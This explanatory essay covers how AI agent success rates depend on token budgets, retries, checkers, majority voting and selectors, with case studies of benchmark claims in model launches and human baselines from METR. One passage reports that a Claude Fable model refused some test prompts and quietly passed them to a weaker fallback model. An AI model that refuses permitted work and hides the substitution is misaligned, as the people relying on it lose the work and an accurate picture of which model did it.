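One alternative is evidence about how engineers built the system. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends that developers make explicit claims about a system's dependability and support them with evidence. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that such evidence can justify extreme claims. If a development method has produced a good enough system in all *n* of its past uses, they put the chance that it will do so again at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is only 92% after ten successes. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Independent teams can each write a version of the program and combine the outputs by vote, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

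Prior knowledge can reduce the amount of testing needed. A contributor to the 2025 mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* criticises Kalra and Paddock for leaving it out. Nobody puts a car on the road without good reasons to expect it to be safe, so the contributor and colleagues calculated how much test driving adds to that confidence. The contributor also complains that people still claim great safety on seriously inadequate evidence.

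A little doubt about the prior knowledge can outweigh everything else. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) expect expert judgement to remain part of safety arguments and look for cautious ways to use it. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in a million uses. In the worst case, the system always fails if the expert is wrong, so the most cautious estimate of its failure rate is just over 1%.

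Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can usefully measure software reliability in at least some cases, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

Field data has resolved part of Kalra and Paddock's question, but only after the cars were carrying passengers. Quartz (2026) reports that the robotaxi company Waymo had driven over 220 million miles by March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers on the same routes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an outside study, found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles.

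Deaths are still too rare for a firm conclusion. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would be involved in about 2.4 deaths over 220 million miles, so a fleet only as safe as they are would still have a 9% chance of being involved in none. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a statistically significant reduction in injury crashes after 5.4 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about 1.2 serious or fatal crashes over that distance. The cars also drive only on mapped city roads, and their software changes. Littlewood and Strigini warn that any repair can introduce a new fault, so miles driven before an update are weaker evidence of how safe the cars are after it.

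## How budgets and retries change the result

Giving an AI system a larger budget for each attempt changes its success rate, whereas running more trials only makes the measured rate more certain. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a recent model on a range of short hacking exercises. The model's 80% time horizon was about 40 minutes with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and about four hours with up to 50 million.

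Suppose someone requires an 80% success rate before saying that this model can do a two-hour exercise. If its success rate falls with task length along METR's curve with a slope of 1, it solves about 57% of two-hour exercises at the smaller budget and 89% at the larger, so it meets the threshold only at the larger budget.

Letting the model try again could also get it over the threshold. Each exercise hides a piece of text, called a flag, and a program can immediately check whether the agent has found it. If every two-hour exercise were equally hard, two attempts of 2.5 million tokens each would find the flag 82% of the time, using a total of 5 million tokens, a tenth of the larger limit. But if nobody could tell the right flag from a wrong one, the user would have to choose between two answers, and the success rate would stay at 57%.

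How a budget changes the result depends on whether the system uses it for more effort within one attempt, more attempts with a checker, or more attempts without a checker.

### Retries with a checker

If the checker never makes a mistake, an agent's chance of succeeding within *k* tries is simply its pass@k, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. On average the agent needs 1/*p* attempts to succeed once, so if each attempt costs *c*,

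expected cost per success = *c*/*p*

An agent that succeeds 30% of the time at $2 an attempt costs $6.67 per success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure agents' ability, attributes this measure to Erol and colleagues, who call it cost-of-pass. A limit on the number of tries leaves some tasks unfinished but doesn't change the cost per success. With a perfect checker, a low success rate only makes each success more expensive. At $2 an attempt, an agent that succeeds 5% of the time passes an 80% threshold if it gets 32 tries, and each success costs $40 on average.

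In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested an open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults with automatic tests. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250, more than the 43% that the best system of the time solved with a single attempt. If the model had had a 15.9% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, it would have solved 94% of them within 16 attempts. The real gain was much smaller because the model had almost no chance on many of the problems.

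*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests of agents must control for cost, because otherwise developers could top a leaderboard simply by spending more. AlphaCode, an earlier program-writing system, solved almost no problems on its first try, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. Accuracy could apparently keep rising as long as developers paid for more retries. The paper recommends plotting accuracy against cost in dollars to find the agents that no other agent beats on both.

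Most checkers do make mistakes. If a checker accepts every success but also wrongly accepts a share *f* of failures, then

chance that an accepted result is right = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Suppose an agent succeeds on 30% of attempts, and a checker accepts every success but also 10% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, the checker accepts 300 successes and 70 failures, so 81% of the accepted results are right. Retrying after each rejection doesn't raise that percentage, because every new attempt has the same chances as the last. To reach 99%, the checker would have to accept fewer than about one failure in 230.

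Retries can make accepted results less reliable when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the agent's 30% average comes from a 60% success rate on half the tasks and 0% on the other half. With one attempt at each task, 81% of accepted results are right. But if the agent keeps trying until the checker accepts something, it eventually submits a wrong result for every impossible task. It completes 47% of tasks correctly instead of 30%, but only 47% of accepted results are right. A user with an imperfect checker should therefore limit the number of tries, even if attempts are cheap.

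### Retries without a checker

If a user can't tell good results from bad, picking one of ten attempts at random succeeds no more often than making a single attempt. The user can submit the most common answer or ask another model to choose, and both methods sometimes help. But Brown and colleagues found that the usual methods of choosing stopped improving after several hundred attempts, even though the chance that at least one attempt was correct kept rising.

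*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, AISI, 2026) found that retries helped models more when a checker told them whether their answers were correct. Six models could submit up to 999 answers in a single run. In one version of the test, they learned after each answer whether it was correct. In the other, they learned only that the software had saved it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the extra submissions raised the share of successful runs by 25.2 percentage points with correctness feedback and by 9.3 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points.

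The gains without feedback still overstate what a user without a checker would get, because the researchers counted a run as a success if any of its submissions was correct. When they scored only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Success rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a correct repair kept it.

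Choosing the best results in hindsight can produce figures that no user could match. METR calculated the time horizon of an imaginary agent that does as well on each task as whichever real agent did best on it. That time horizon was about 10 hours at a 50% success rate, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR doesn't think anyone could build an agent nearly as good as the imaginary one if it had only one attempt per task.

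Even a perfect checker can't prevent harm if it checks the result only after an irreversible action, such as a payment or a deletion. An agent that keeps retrying will fail (1 − *p*)/*p* times on average before its first success, where *p* is its success rate per attempt. At a 30% success rate, it makes 2.3 wrong payments for each right one, and at 90% it still makes one for every nine right ones. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists wrong charges and refunds as the most common violations of its safety rules. A company can still use retries if the agent only drafts the payment and someone checks the draft before the money goes out; otherwise, the relevant success rate is pass@1.

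### More effort within one attempt

A longer attempt can help even without an outside checker, because the agent has time to test its own work and correct mistakes. But the returns diminish. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, which is about 5.4 points per doubling. If the trend continued, reaching 80% would take about 31 billion tokens, more than 600 times as many as reaching 30%.

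Such a trend can't continue forever, since success rates stop at 100%, and it may level off much earlier. *EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, gave five models at least 12 hours on each of 134 long tasks and tracked their best score so far. The average scores followed an S-shaped curve closely:

score after time *t* = *S* / (1 + (*m*/*t*)ᵇ)

Here *S* is the ceiling on the agent's score, *m* is the time it takes to reach half of that ceiling, and *b* sets how steeply the score rises. If success rates follow the same curve with *b* = 1, an agent with a ceiling of 90% needs eight times *m* to reach 80%. An agent with a ceiling of 85% needs 16 times *m*, and one with a ceiling of 80% approaches 80% but never reaches it. An agent that misses a threshold may therefore have had too small a budget, or it may be unable to reach the threshold on any budget.

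Testers can sometimes tell which it is without completing the full run. *EdgeBench* fitted the curve to only the first six and a half hours and predicted the average scores up to the twelfth hour with a typical error of less than one point. This worked for averages over many tasks, but scores on single tasks often stayed flat for hours and then jumped, so an agent's slow start on one task is weak evidence of whether it will finish.

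Larger budgets help most on long tasks. AISI found that agents need thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first and shortens the measured time horizon. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million moved the estimated 80% horizon on AISI's hacking exercises from about two hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since AISI puts the longest exercise in the set at 12 hours. The higher limit also made progress look faster, with a trend over the past year that was about 60% steeper.

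METR found much smaller effects on software tasks. It allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. METR (2026) later raised the limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 8 million tokens to 32 million, and the model's time horizon barely changed. These results don't contradict AISI's, because hacking often benefits from a long search through possible weaknesses. AISI also found that newer models made better use of extra tokens than older ones, so today's models might gain more than the two METR tested.

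McFadyen and colleagues compared several kinds of task using the same scaffold. The table gives the average gain from raising each benchmark's usual budget to a much larger one. It also compares using the larger budget for one long attempt with splitting it equally among ten short ones, counting a success if any of the ten was correct.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
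|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |

The gains on the two programming benchmarks were small partly because the budgets were already large. On the same two benchmarks, AISI found that performance rose by about 25% when the budget increased from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the test used only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is less than one and a half problems. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times the usual one added only 0.3 points.

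### One long attempt or several short ones

The retry formula overstates the benefit of repeated short attempts when a model's success rate varies across tasks. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. According to the formula, at least one of 25 separate 2-million-token attempts, which also total 50 million tokens, would succeed 72% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a 5% average usually means that the model solves a few tasks quite often and has almost no chance on the rest unless it can work for longer.

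Ten short attempts beat one long attempt on all four benchmarks in the table, but on three of them only close to the full budget. On FrontierMath, the single long attempt was ahead until the total reached about 9 million tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the models answered without tools, short attempts were already ahead at about 219,000 tokens. Newer models also gained less from starting again. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one, even at the full budget. *EdgeBench* likewise found that agents did better in one continuous run than with independent restarts, because they could build on what they had learned.

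Buyers who want the lowest cost per success have a different aim from testers who want the highest success rate. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success first fell and then rose as the budget increased. With a very small budget, almost every attempt ends before it can succeed. With a very large one, most of the extra money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. The cost per success, *c*/*p*, is lowest where spending 1% more on each attempt raises the success rate by 1% of its current value. A buyer with a good checker might set the budget there and retry failed attempts, even if the success rate of a single attempt is far below 80%.

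### Where to set the limit

One proposal is to cap an agent's budget at what a person would cost for the same work. This suits an employer deciding whether to use an agent or hire someone, and it prevents developers from setting records by spending more than anyone would pay for the work. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, compares such records to Formula 1 racing, which shows what is possible but not what is practical. He estimated from a METR chart that at its full time horizon of an hour and a half, where it failed half the tasks, OpenAI's o3 cost $350 per hour of human working time, compared with $120 for a software engineer.

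Ord cautions that the chart estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from those of an older model, so the true costs may have been several times lower. His method probably also overstates the costs. He divides the budget an agent needs to reach a given time horizon by the length of that horizon, but that budget must also be large enough for the agent to succeed at some much longer tasks, and those successes help raise the horizon.

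Limiting an agent's spending to what a person would cost might also make little difference in practice. Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, while two hours of an engineer's time at Ord's rate would cost $240. If an agent does exceed the spending limit, falling prices may soon bring it under. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At that pace, a cost of $350 an hour would drop below the engineer's rate of $120 in about six to eight months.

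The argument for leaving the budget open is that a low limit can hide what a model can do. This matters most for dangerous abilities, since an attacker may be willing to pay far more than a person's wages. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that many programming benchmarks stop at $1 to $10 per task. In Epoch AI's own benchmark, MirrorCode, models must rebuild existing programs without seeing their code, and one attempt cost $2,600 and ran for 19 days. Adamczewski, Owen and Rein, who created the benchmark, still limit leaderboard runs to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, with three attempts per task.

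Large budgets also make it harder to run enough trials. Showing a 99% success rate takes 299 attempts without a failure, which would cost almost $780,000 at $2,600 each. A tester with a fixed sum must therefore choose between a rough estimate of how an agent performs with a huge budget and a precise estimate of how it performs with a small one. Small budgets can also keep strong models distinguishable when a larger budget would let all of them solve nearly everything, but this stops working as models improve. AISI reports that the newest models it tested solved almost all of its longest hacking exercises even when limited to 2.5 million tokens.

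McFadyen and colleagues, among others, recommend publishing the success rate as a curve over a wide range of budgets. This is the best default because readers need the success rate at different budgets and can't work it out from a single score. An employer can look it up at the cost of a human worker, and a security agency can look it up at the largest budgets. METR points out that one number is enough if the curve is nearly flat.

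A curve of success rate against budget can mislead if testers produce it by cutting long runs short. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, gives each agent a maximum cost and then works out how many tasks it had solved at every lower cost. The agents weren't told their budgets. An agent may plan differently if told its budget is small, so the curve may understate what it could do with that budget. METR has seen scores jump at the end of some runs, when models received a reminder to submit before their tokens ran out. It recommends telling both agents and people their budgets, though nobody yet knows how much difference this makes.

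People who need a single number could use METR's "expenditure horizon", the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person given the same money. The Decoder reports that some models had horizons of a few thousand dollars on NanoGPT, a task in which they improve the training of a small language model. People had put an estimated $250,000 of effort into the same task. METR tested only older models, so the figure for current ones could be considerably higher.

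Most published scores don't come with a stated cost or token limit. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 papers, leaderboards, company launch announcements and other sources that reported results on their five main benchmarks. Of these, 57 gave no cost limit, 42 gave no token limit and 28 didn't specify how many answers the model could submit.

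## Majority-vote and best-of-n scores in model launches

A launch announcement may report a single score for a system that made 64 attempts at every question. In a majority vote, the system submits the answer that occurs most often among its attempts (with 64 attempts, developers write cons@64, for "consensus"). In best-of-n, it makes *n* attempts and submits the one that a selector, usually another model, ranks highest. Both methods must choose one answer without knowing which attempts are right. Pass@k doesn't require this choice, because it counts a question as solved if any of the *k* attempts is correct.

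OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini reports that o3 solved 59% of professional-level hacking exercises within 12 attempts. Attackers don't need a vote or selector to choose among the attempts, because they can recognise a correct flag, the hidden string that proves an exercise is solved.

### When voting helps

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives the right one with chance *p* at each attempt, independently of the others. For an odd number of votes *k*,

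success rate of the vote = Σ C(*k*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed over *i* from (*k* + 1)/2 to *k*

Taking a majority vote over five attempts at a question raises a 60% success rate to 68% and lowers a 40% rate to 32%. With 63 votes, the rates become 95% and 5%. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result in 1785 as an argument about juries. Voting makes a model more consistent, so it does worse on questions it usually gets wrong. If a model has a 60% success rate on half the questions in a test and a 40% rate on the other half, its average score is 50% with or without voting.

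Voting works much better when wrong answers are scattered. The answer to a question in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition that developers often use as a test, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so two faulty solutions often end in different numbers. The right answer can then win with less than half the votes, because it only needs more than any other answer. If a model is right 40% of the time and no two wrong attempts ever agree, at least two of five attempts are right 66% of the time, and the right answer wins. Exactly one is right 26% of the time, and the right answer wins a fifth of those five-way ties if the system breaks them at random. Voting therefore raises the success rate from 40% to 71%, whereas it would lower it to 32% if all the wrong attempts agreed.

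Majority voting over many attempts lowers accuracy on a question when the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, a majority vote over 64 attempts is right only about 17% of the time, although at least one of the 64 attempts is almost certain to be right. As the number of attempts grows, the score on a whole test approaches the share of questions for which the model's most common answer is right.

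### Choosing between repairs

Agent tasks often have no single answer to count. Two correct repairs of the same program rarely match character for character, so 64 attempts may produce 64 different repairs with one vote each. A developer could run all the repaired programs on the same inputs and group those that behave alike, but this requires well-chosen inputs, and written reports have no obvious equivalent.

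Developers therefore use a selector. Suppose an agent makes two attempts and, when exactly one of them is right, the selector picks it with chance *a*. Then

success rate of best-of-2 = *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*) × *a*

A best-of-n score measures the selector as well as the model. If an agent with a 60% success rate makes two attempts and the selector guesses between them (*a* = 50%), the rate stays at 60%. A selector that picks the correct attempt 80% of the time when only one is correct raises the rate to 74%, and a perfect selector raises it to 84%, the agent's pass@2. A selector that always picks the wrong attempt in those cases lowers the rate to 36%, the agent's pass^2.

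*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) describes a way to select among candidate software repairs. An agent explores the program's files and writes a list of criteria for a good repair, and the system then scores each candidate against the list. Criteria based only on the description of the fault can miss the project's conventions, which makes the scores less precise.

### Grok 3's 64 votes

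xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025. Its *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reports a score of 93.3% on the 2025 AIME at the "highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) also gives the single-attempt scores and the score of the OpenAI model that xAI compared Grok 3 with.

| Model | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, vote of 64 |
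|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, at high effort | 86.6% | Not given |
| Grok 3 mini | 82.0% | 90.8% |
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

Grok 3 scores lowest of the three models on a single attempt. It ranks first with voting, but only because the voting scores don't include o3-mini. Voting also reverses the order of xAI's two models, but the AIME has only 30 questions a year, so small gaps mean little.

LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* reproduces the argument that followed on X. Boris Power of OpenAI complained that the Grok team had incentives "to cheat and deceive in evals" and wrote that o3-mini was better than Grok 3 in every test. Igor Babuschkin of xAI replied, "We just used the same method you guys used".

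Power was right about the AIME comparison. If voting had removed about half of o3-mini's errors, as it did for Grok 3 mini, o3-mini would also have scored about 93%, level with Grok 3. That assumption is a guess, but xAI's lead could have come entirely from the voting. The accusation of deceit is harder to support, because xAI's announcement names the method next to the score. Babuschkin also had a precedent in OpenAI's September 2024 launch of o1, where charts showed 64-vote scores as shaded extensions of the bars. But those charts compared OpenAI's models with one another and gave scores with and without voting for each.

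The label was easily lost when others repeated the scores. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, a news summary, attributes Grok 3's reasoning scores to a large but unspecified amount of computation. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token* compares three models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It lists Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 84.8% with parallel attempts, Grok 3 at 84.6% with 64 votes and o3-mini at 79.7% with high effort. According to *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, Claude's best GPQA results came from generating 256 responses to each question and having a learned scoring model pick one. The ranking therefore compares a best-of-256 score for Claude with a 64-vote score for Grok 3 and, in all likelihood, a single-attempt score for o3-mini.

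### Two scores for o3

OpenAI's preview of o3 in December 2024 came with a clearer account of the number of attempts. The nonprofit ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 on the same 100 puzzles. The post doesn't specify whether the system used a vote or a selector to turn the 1,024 samples into an answer.

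The samples averaged about 56,000 tokens in both settings, so the larger budget produced more samples, not longer ones. Willison noted in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that the cost of the larger setting was undisclosed at launch. ARC Prize later used the price of a related model to estimate it at $4,560 per puzzle, compared with $26 for the smaller setting and about $5 for a person. By those estimates, each additional puzzle the larger setting solved cost about $38,000. ARC Prize has since required a measure of efficiency, such as cost, alongside every score.

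Customers never got a model that matched either result. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) found that the o3 released in April 2025 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, and that it did not offer the preview's level of computing power. OpenAI had also trained the preview on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but had not trained the released model on them directly. Because several things changed at once, nobody can tell how much of the drop came from making fewer attempts.

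The same tests show how much a score depends on how missing answers are counted. At medium effort, o3 answered 93 of the 100 puzzles. ARC Prize counted the other seven as failures, which gave a score of 53%. Leaving them out would have raised it to 57%. At high effort, o3 answered only 37 puzzles and got 82% of those right, which is about 30% of the full set. ARC Prize kept the high-effort result off its leaderboard because the puzzles o3 finished were probably the easier ones.

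### FrontierMath and the limits of the voting explanation

In December 2024, OpenAI also claimed a result for o3 on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said that other models solved less than 2% of the problems, while o3 solved over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings" (BusinessGhana, *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*). The released model scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025 (Gülen, 2025).

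Results for the smaller o3-mini suggest that differences other than voting can produce a gap just as large. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes OpenAI as reporting that o3-mini solved over 32% of problems "on the first attempt" when it was told to use a Python tool. Epoch AI measured 11%. OpenAI's figure was for first attempts, so choosing among several submissions can't explain the threefold difference. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold or more computing power. OpenAI had also run the full problem set, but Epoch AI didn't know enough about its methods to be sure what caused the difference.

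OpenAI also had an advantage unrelated to the number of attempts. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems and can see the solutions, except those to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was preparing to withhold. This access doesn't prove that OpenAI trained o3 on the solutions, but it is a good reason to give more weight to tests run by others. Even so, an independent tester's scores depend on its setup. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that new scaffolds, environments and token limits significantly raised models' scores on that set of software repairs in February 2026.

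### Anthropic's discarded repairs

Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet a week after Grok 3 and reported two scores on SWE-bench Verified. For the higher score, which Anthropic called "high compute", the system made several attempts at each problem and discarded any that broke the project's existing tests. A scoring model ranked the remaining attempts, and the system submitted the top one.

This method doesn't use the answer key. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that the benchmark marks a repair with tests that fail until the fault is fixed and regression tests that check whether everything else still works. A programmer can run a project's existing tests before accepting a repair, so discarding attempts that fail them is a realistic step. But a repair that changes nothing would also pass those tests, so the scoring model has to pick out the repairs that fix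 the fault.

Papernotes' *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet* reports a score of 63.7% without this procedure and 70.3% with it, on 489 of the 500 problems. Towards AI gives the ordinary score as 62.3%, which equals 63.7% of 489 problems if the other 11 count as failures. On the same basis, the higher score would be 68.8%. So about 1.5 of the eight points between 62.3% and 70.3% come from leaving out 11 problems, and the rest come from choosing among several attempts.

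Both of Claude's scores were well above o1's 48.9%. The choice of score mattered more against o3, for which OpenAI had reported 71.7%. Claude trailed o3 by nine points on the ordinary score but by less than two on the higher one. Anthropic's product page *The best AI for developers* shows only "70.3%" and the statement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet leads on the benchmark, with no mention beside the figure of extra attempts.

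Anthropic continued to publish both kinds of score. *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), by Verdent, a company that sells a coding agent, lists Anthropic's results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as 77.2%, or 82.0% with parallel computing. For Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, *SWE-bench* lists 93.9% at maximum effort, averaged over five trials. This average estimates pass@1 and, unlike a best-of-five score, gives the model no credit for repeated tries.

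### What the launches of 2026 disclose

Announcements now often give an effort setting, which controls how long a model works on each attempt. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports Anthropic's launch comparison on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a software change is good enough to accept into a real project. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%. Fable ran at Xhigh effort and Carbon at Medium, so the eight-point gap reflects the settings as well as the models.

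Fable scored lower on this test at Max effort than at Xhigh. Anthropic's system card puts its average cost per task at $6.72 at High and $44.70 at Max. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at Max scored nearly the same as Fable at High but cost $12.82 per task, nearly twice as much, even though its price per token is half of Fable's.

OpenAI has begun to include cost in its performance claims. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports the company's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a computer-use test at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

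OpenAI added that Fable's result on Agents' Last Exam excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had replaced it. Such substitutions are a newer problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the earlier Claude Fable 5 refused some test prompts and passed others to the weaker Opus 4.8, and that professional testers couldn't readily tell which model was answering. Excluding those tasks gives a better measure of the model itself, but a customer who sends similar requests will get the fallback. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* instead includes "Default Fallback" in the tested system's name and lists $26.54 and 44.1 minutes per task beside the score.

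An effort setting such as "Max" could describe one long attempt or 64 short ones from which the system chose an answer. Cost is a better clue if the tester includes discarded attempts, but the developer still has to publish the number of attempts and the selection method separately.

### When a voted score is fair

If a company sells a service that makes 64 attempts behind the scenes and returns one answer chosen by vote, the customer sees a single attempt by a more expensive system. The voted score is then the service's pass@1, and the company can fairly compare it with a rival's pass@1 as long as it states the price. At 10 cents per model call, each answer costs $6.40 to produce.

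By this standard, the o3 preview's scores didn't apply to any product customers could buy, because OpenAI didn't offer that much computing power in the released model. xAI told users to press a "Think" button for Grok 3's reasoning, but didn't say in its announcement that the button starts 64 attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's customers could pay for several attempts, but they would have needed their own scoring model to choose the best one.

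Some people defend these scores by arguing that a benchmark measures capability rather than cost. They have a point. Nobody knows that the system can reach 87.5% until a developer tries 1,024 samples, and anyone who can afford 64 calls to a model can take a vote on a mathematics question without the developer's help. A voted score supports a capability claim that lists the number of votes among its conditions.

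Even if cost is irrelevant, a score from 64 attempts shouldn't be compared with a rival's score from one, because the rival should have 64 attempts too. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* argued in 2024 that people could no longer compare two systems by their output alone. Its example was o1-preview, which roughly matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on ARC Prize's puzzles but took about ten times as long.

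### What to publish beside a score

Developers should report the single-attempt success rate with every voted or selected score, because it is the only figure they can produce for any model, whether or not the task has an answer to vote on. Snorkel AI (2026) reports pass@1, pass^3, pass@3 and output cost for its software benchmark. If a launch also includes a vote or best-of-n result, readers need the number of attempts, the selection method and any tests or other information the selector used. The cost and time should cover all attempts, including discarded ones. The developer should also name the effort setting and scaffold, state how it counted missing answers, omitted tasks and fallback models, and give the same details for every rival in the chart.

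The product page for Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have stated that the model solved 63.7% of 489 problems in one attempt, and 70.3% when a scoring model chose among several attempts. A buyer would still want to know how many attempts the scoring model chose from and how much they cost.

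## Human success rates as the reference point

Buyers often want to know how a model compares with people, but launch charts compare it with rival models. A common argument is that a system can do a task if it succeeds at least as often as a competent person under the same conditions. We say that an experienced mechanic can diagnose engine faults even if he gets one in five wrong, so it seems unfair to require 99% from a machine before saying that it can diagnose them too. The standard also varies sensibly with the task, since people copy phone numbers almost perfectly but often miss rare diseases.

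The argument assumes that someone has measured how often people succeed, that the people and the system worked under the same conditions, and that those people were the right comparison. METR's records of its paid experts show how easily each assumption can fail.

### How often METR's experts succeeded

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues used over 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, to set the task lengths behind METR's time horizons. The people attempting the tasks had about five years of relevant experience on average.

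On single-step tasks that take seconds, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts, or 95%, partly because METR had dropped the tasks that more than one person failed. On the longer tasks, which take from a minute to 30 hours, they succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, or 51%. An appendix lists about 460 attempts for the same 286 successes, which would make the rate 62%. METR had confirmed that at least one person could complete each of these tasks, so the failures don't mean that the tasks were impossible.

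On METR's longest tasks, the human experts' success rate was often below 50%. When METR applied its horizon method to them, their 50% horizon was about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in the same study, so by this measure it had already overtaken the experts.

METR considers the 1.5-hour figure artificially low. It paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others, so someone stuck on a hard task could earn more by guessing or by giving up and moving on to another. Some people lacked the expertise for their task, and others stopped for unclear reasons, perhaps because they got bored. An engineer wouldn't normally abandon a repair their employer needs just because another task pays better. The figure probably understates what competent people can do, though nobody knows by how much.

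METR also typically collected only about four human attempts per task, according to Nguyen and Fithian. Even if all four succeed, they show at 95% confidence only that the true human success rate on that task is above 47%. Four attempts are therefore too few to establish that people would pass an 80% threshold on a task.

### Task lengths that leave out the failures

METR calculates a task's length only from successful human attempts. If two people finish a task in one hour and four hours, and two others give up after six, the task's length is still two hours, the geometric mean of the two successful times. Leaving out failures makes hard tasks look shorter, so a model that completes them appears less capable than it is.

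METR left out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. It acknowledges that treating a failed six-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than six hours would increase the measured task lengths. ErnestScribbler found in November 2026 that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would rise from 4 hours 49 minutes to roughly six to seven hours. The change is smaller than the uncertainty METR reports for this model, but it raises every model's horizon.

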